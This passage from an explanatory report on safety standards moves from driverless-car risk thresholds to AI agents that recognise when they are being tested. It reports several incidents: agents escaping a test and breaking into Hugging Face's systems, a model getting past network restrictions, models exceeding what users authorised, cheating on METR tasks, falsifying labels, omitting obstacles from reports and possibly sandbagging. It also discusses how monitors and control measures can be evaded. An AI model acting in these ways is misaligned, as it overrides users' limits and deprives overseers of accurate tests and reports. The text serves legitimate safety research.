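People disagree about how safe these laws should require a system to be. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated US road deaths if regulators allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all the futures they modelled. Over 30 years it saved more lives in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million.

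The result depends on how much the early cars would improve after release, as a simplified version shows. Suppose driverless cars replace human drivers who would otherwise kill 10,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year, so waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer would lead to 10,000 more deaths. If the early cars would also have become 90% safer by then, waiting would never make up for those deaths. But if they had stayed at 10%, the later cars would save 8,000 more lives a year and would make up for the deaths about 15 months after their release.

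The argument for early release is therefore strong only if cars keep improving after release, as Kalra and Groves assumed. Software updates make that plausible. The argument also requires that early crashes don't turn the public or regulators against the technology. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The driverless car struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because of how the company had reported the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

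Philip Koopman, who criticised averages in Waymo's case, objects to RAND's use of total deaths as a measure as well as to its assumptions. Total deaths can fall while risk shifts from people inside cars to people outside them, who don't benefit from the ride. He also argues that a company's promise to save lives later doesn't excuse careless driving now. RAND's model can't account for either objection because it only adds up deaths.

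Families for Safe Streets, a US group that campaigns to end traffic deaths, has proposed a rule that would require driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than them in any single operational design domain. Regulators would also be able to suspend a company for persistent traffic violations, such as passing stopped school buses, even if nobody was hurt. The group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, explains the proposal in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*.

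Whether Waymo meets the first half of the rule depends on which crashes one counts. By its own figures to June 2026, it had about 19 times fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, but only 5.6 times fewer crashes with any injury. Conner doesn't say which measure the rule would use. If it used deaths, showing a tenfold improvement on RAND's rate for human drivers would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death.

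### What the public will accept

Ten times safer falls between two figures from a public survey. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of people to consider the risk tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the traffic risk at the time.

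In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan report three studies, with 4,566 participants, of why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars. Many people trust algorithms less than they trust other people. Many also think they drive better than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. This is a practical reason to compare the car with a careful driver, since many people see themselves as one.

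Both studies asked about hypothetical cars, and most participants had probably never ridden in a driverless one, so their answers may change with experience. The studies also mainly asked people to think as buyers or passengers, but pedestrians haven't chosen the risk. Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, estimated from accident figures that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than ones imposed on them. His method was crude, but the difference is another argument against letting passengers' gains offset pedestrians' losses.

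### Fewer deaths in total, more among pedestrians

Suppose a country replaces human drivers with driverless cars over a distance in which the humans would have killed 100 people. The cars protect their passengers well but are worse at seeing pedestrians in the dark:

| Deaths | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants by day | 35 | 10 |
| Vehicle occupants at night | 35 | 10 |
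| Pedestrians by day | 10 | 10 |
| Pedestrians at night | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths fall by 40%, and pedestrian deaths rise from 30 to 40. The rules disagree about this fleet:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| RAND's early release (10% safer than average) | Passes easily |
| UN and China | Depends on how many people careful drivers would have killed, and on whether the risk to pedestrians is unreasonable |
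| Britain's draft principles | Meets the aim of safer roads overall, but fails if the minister finds a third more pedestrian deaths disproportionate |
| US competency tests | Fails only if the tests include pedestrians in the dark and are hard enough |
| EU AI Act, if it applied to cars | Depends on whether the pedestrian detector's accuracy is "appropriate" |
| Koopman's objection to shifted risk | Fails |
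| Families for Safe Streets | Fails, because the fleet is only 1.7 times safer |

The fleet is worse than careful drivers if they would have killed 50 people over the same distance, and better if they would have killed 70. Nobody has that figure, so an authority would have to judge for each crash whether a careful driver would have avoided it. That might well expose the fleet's night-time problem, because investigators would keep finding pedestrians whom an attentive driver would have seen.

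The Families for Safe Streets rule rejects the fleet because the fleet reduces deaths only from 100 to 60, not tenfold. The tenfold requirement protects pedestrians here because a fleet that meets it kills at most 10 people in total, fewer than the 30 pedestrians human drivers would have killed. The rule's ban on being worse in any domain doesn't catch the rise in pedestrian deaths if regulators treat day and night as the domains, because total deaths fall in both, from 45 to 20 by day and from 55 to 40 at night. To catch it, they would have to define a narrower domain, such as unlit streets with many pedestrians.

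That protection covers only groups that make up at least a tenth of today's deaths. Pedestrians account for about 18% of US road deaths, but cyclists for only about 3%. A fleet could kill three times as many cyclists as human drivers do and still be ten times safer overall. Britain's draft principle would at least require someone to consider cyclists.

All these verdicts assume that the regulator already has the figures in the table. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, it would take about 9.2 billion miles to reach 100 deaths, roughly 34 times Waymo's total mileage. Even over that distance, if the expected number of pedestrian deaths were still 30, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 40 or more. The fall in total deaths would be unmistakable by then, so a regulator that counted only deaths would see the benefit long before it could be sure of the harm to pedestrians. It could detect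 a shift of harm toward pedestrians much sooner by counting injuries, and Waymo's pedestrian injury record shows no sign of such a shift in the cities the company has compared.

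## General-purpose AI models that can recognise a test

The rules for driverless cars assume that officials know roughly what the car will do. A large language model has no such fixed task. Developers train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. If they also let it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, it becomes an agent, which can work through a long task without a person directing each step. The same agent might repair software, book flights and sort medical records.

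A general-purpose AI agent has no operational design domain like a robotaxi's, because its users can ask for almost anything. Nobody knows its operational profile either. Developers can count past requests, but people will give a more capable model tasks they never gave the old one.

Testing a general-purpose AI model can itself do harm, whereas a crash in a driving simulator hurts nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports.

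A language model's input often contains clues to why someone has set the task, such as a company that doesn't exist or a password left in an oddly convenient place, and the model's behaviour may depend on those clues. None of the earlier systems posed this difficulty. SMIRK's network, for example, cannot take account of whether an image comes from a test.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and some of this reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test. In one experimental training run, the share of samples with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the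 researchers altered the reasoning to treat the situation as a test, covert actions became rarer, and when they altered it to treat the situation as real, covert actions became more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, includes a newer measurement by Apollo. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend.

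These percentages count only what a model writes down. To measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers with the measure that the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

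*EvalDetectBench* (2026) criticises Needham and colleagues for putting the same questions to every model and for assuming that it made no difference which model had produced a transcript. Both choices affected the scores, so a ranking of models by this ability is less certain than the precision of the scores suggests. *EvalDetectBench* also separates the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to think about tests unprompted and act on the conclusion. The tendency matters more for judging safety tests, but the paper measures only the ability because methods for measuring the tendency are still immature.

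A third approach looks inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to classify a prompt from the numbers the network calculates while processing it. In all six models examined, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. This shows that the networks contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but a probe alone can't show that the networks use it.

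The clues that models use to recognise a test also seem to change as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) covers six fairly small models. The smaller ones mainly responded to a prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned from its content. If that pattern continues in much larger models, testers will gain little by removing exam-like formatting.

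### What recognition does to a measured failure rate

All the statistical methods in the earlier cases treat test runs as a sample of the behaviour that people will see in use. Suppose an agent takes a share r of test runs for tests. It misbehaves at a rate a in those runs and at a rate b in the rest:

measured rate = r · a + (1 − r) · b

If an agent recognises 60% of the test runs as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the others, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%. In real use, where the agent rarely mistakes the situation for a test, the rate is close to 1%. Testers could tolerate an error of that size. But if the agent recognises 99.9% of the test runs, the measured rate is 0.001%, about a thousand times too low.

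Apollo's results show why it matters which of these cases applies. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra recognised half of the runs as tests and falsified no labels in those, its rate in the others would be 0.34%, still about 100 times lower than Sol's. Astra would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs for its rate in the rest to match Sol's. Its reasoning contains remarks about being tested in far fewer runs than that, so this improvement is probably not just an effect of recognition. But nobody knows how often Astra responds to clues without mentioning them.

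The problem is likely to be worst in the most important tests. Testers can easily imitate a request to tidy a spreadsheet, but a convincing opportunity to do serious damage is much harder to build, so a model may recognise almost every test that offers one. More runs would then add little. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 runs without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model recognised all but 30 of those runs as tests, the remaining 30 support a limit of only 1 in 10 for situations it does not recognise as tests.

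Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where the internet appeared to be available. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source software that was not part of its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The overall figure in AISI's published results is higher. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

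Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had described real systems as simulated before taking actions outside their task. A model that mistakes real systems for a test could do real damage, even if it would behave well whenever it recognised them as real.

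### One model with three time horizons

Test results also depend on what testers do when a model cheats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It expresses this 50% time horizon in the hours a skilled person would need, not the hours the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

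In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

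| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three and cheats in the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the horizon is below 16 hours. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is somewhat longer than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon may be far longer.

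Once the model succeeds in more than half of the longest tasks, the tester has to extend the trend beyond them to estimate the horizon. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% on one-hour tasks to 70% on 16-hour tasks. If the log-odds of success keep falling by the same amount each time the tasks double in length, the rate will reach 50% at about 1,250 hours. If the rate on 16-hour tasks is 65% instead, the horizon drops to about 150 hours. A difference of five percentage points changes the estimate about eightfold. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated made this problem worse, because it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

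The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed should count cheating as failure. For someone who wants to know whether the model could do dangerous work, counting it as failure may underestimate the danger, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgement may well be correct, but METR based little of it on its own measurement.

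METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI did not change the post's conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that notices cheating would probably also notice something worse. METR would therefore worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months later. According to OpenAI, it misbehaved less than Sol in most tests, and its reasoning gave monitors less evidence of the misbehaviour that remained. These results fit METR's warning, but a model that really is better behaved could also produce them.

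### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. In the tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" in either respect (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

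The bar was partly a compromise between an agent that stops at every obstacle, which is safe but not very useful, and one that oversteps its limits. Digital Trends reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent persistent without letting it overstep.

Jain described the bar only in words. Outsiders don't know how many tests the model failed, by how much it missed the bar, or whether OpenAI had set a numerical threshold beforehand, as IDx had to before its eye-screening trial. Still, the decision shows that tests can stop a release, even at considerable cost to the company. It also fits the idea that failures are easier to interpret than passes, because a model that oversteps its limits in a test has at least shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

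OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. It planned to investigate the cause and to train the model with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Such training may remove the fault, or it may mainly teach the model to do well in situations that resemble the tests. To tell which, testers need situations that were not used in the training.

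OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it before the release, after cutting off the models' internet access. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests.

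Leaving out known obstacles resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may be milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may think that its additional monitoring compensates for it. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or the company changed its standard.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and draws a gloomier conclusion. He argues that if more of the tests mislead each time, a similar score means that developers are losing ground. The new model's scores fell slightly in some tests of biological knowledge, and he suspects that it recognised it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements on its own biological tests. Underperformance would explain the difference, but so would the fact that the two sets of tests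 measured different things.

### Safety cases before training continues

Both Astra decisions came at the end of development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training of frontier models (the most capable ones) may continue. Training a pedestrian detector endangers nobody, so its developers can wait to argue that it is safe until someone wants to install it in a car. But an agent already uses tools during training and may reach other people's computers. OpenAI's September pause began after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run.

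OpenAI had already made a similar decision informally. After the Hugging Face break-in, it held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements. A safety case would have to give the reasons for such a restart in a form that someone else could challenge.

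Before these incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Providing that explanation will be difficult. A safety case covers deployment "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. SMIRK's safety case needed 34 items of evidence to cover a single pedestrian on a clear country road. A general-purpose model has no single context, and it keeps changing during training.

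The developer could argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, as METR did for Sol. That argument weakens as models improve, and it fails if a model underperforms on purpose. The developer could argue instead that the model behaves well, but most of the evidence would come from tests that the model may recognise. The remaining option is to argue that isolation and monitoring would prevent serious harm even if the model misbehaved. This argument depends least on the model's good behaviour, and engineers can test network restrictions with ordinary methods. But the July and September incidents both involved restrictions that OpenAI had expected to hold.

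The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that pre-release tests had become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The report also warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in practice.

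### How much of the evidence can be restored

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step and had the models Astra and Sol redo that step. Another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra therefore had 53% fewer flagged runs than Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

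The copies were good but not perfect. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's copy 42.6% of the time, whereas it would choose a perfect copy half the time. OpenAI also compared only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is the best evidence so far that a test can remain useful when models sometimes recognise it, though they may also have recognised tests without writing it down.

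Replaying ordinary work is much less informative about rare disasters. OpenAI's monitor has a higher category for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and it flagged no actions in that category. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks, or more than 500 cases in 10 million tasks. This bound holds only if the monitor, which serves as the test oracle, would have noticed every case. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, and the company warns that outside users may behave differently.

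Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of imitation because the work is real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that failed, when a limited group of employees tried it, in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. This shows that monitoring can find what testing misses, but only after the model has acted. A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect would be safer. Both kinds become less useful if models give them less evidence to examine, as OpenAI found with Astra. METR adds that outsiders cannot determine by testing a model before release whether it has learned to avoid the monitors, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

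Researchers who study model internals hope to make a model respond to a test as if it were real use. Singh and Chaudhary removed clues from prompts and altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Across 200 prompts that had strongly triggered recognition, doing both changed the models' behaviour in 70.58% of cases on average, more than either step alone. If this worked reliably, testers could compare a model's behaviour with and without recognition instead of guessing at the difference.

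So far the evidence comes from models far smaller than Astra and from prompts chosen because recognition was strong. Altering a network's internal signals may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. Researchers would have to show that the altered model behaves as the unaltered one does in real use, but they have almost no real cases for comparison in the rare, dangerous situations that matter most.
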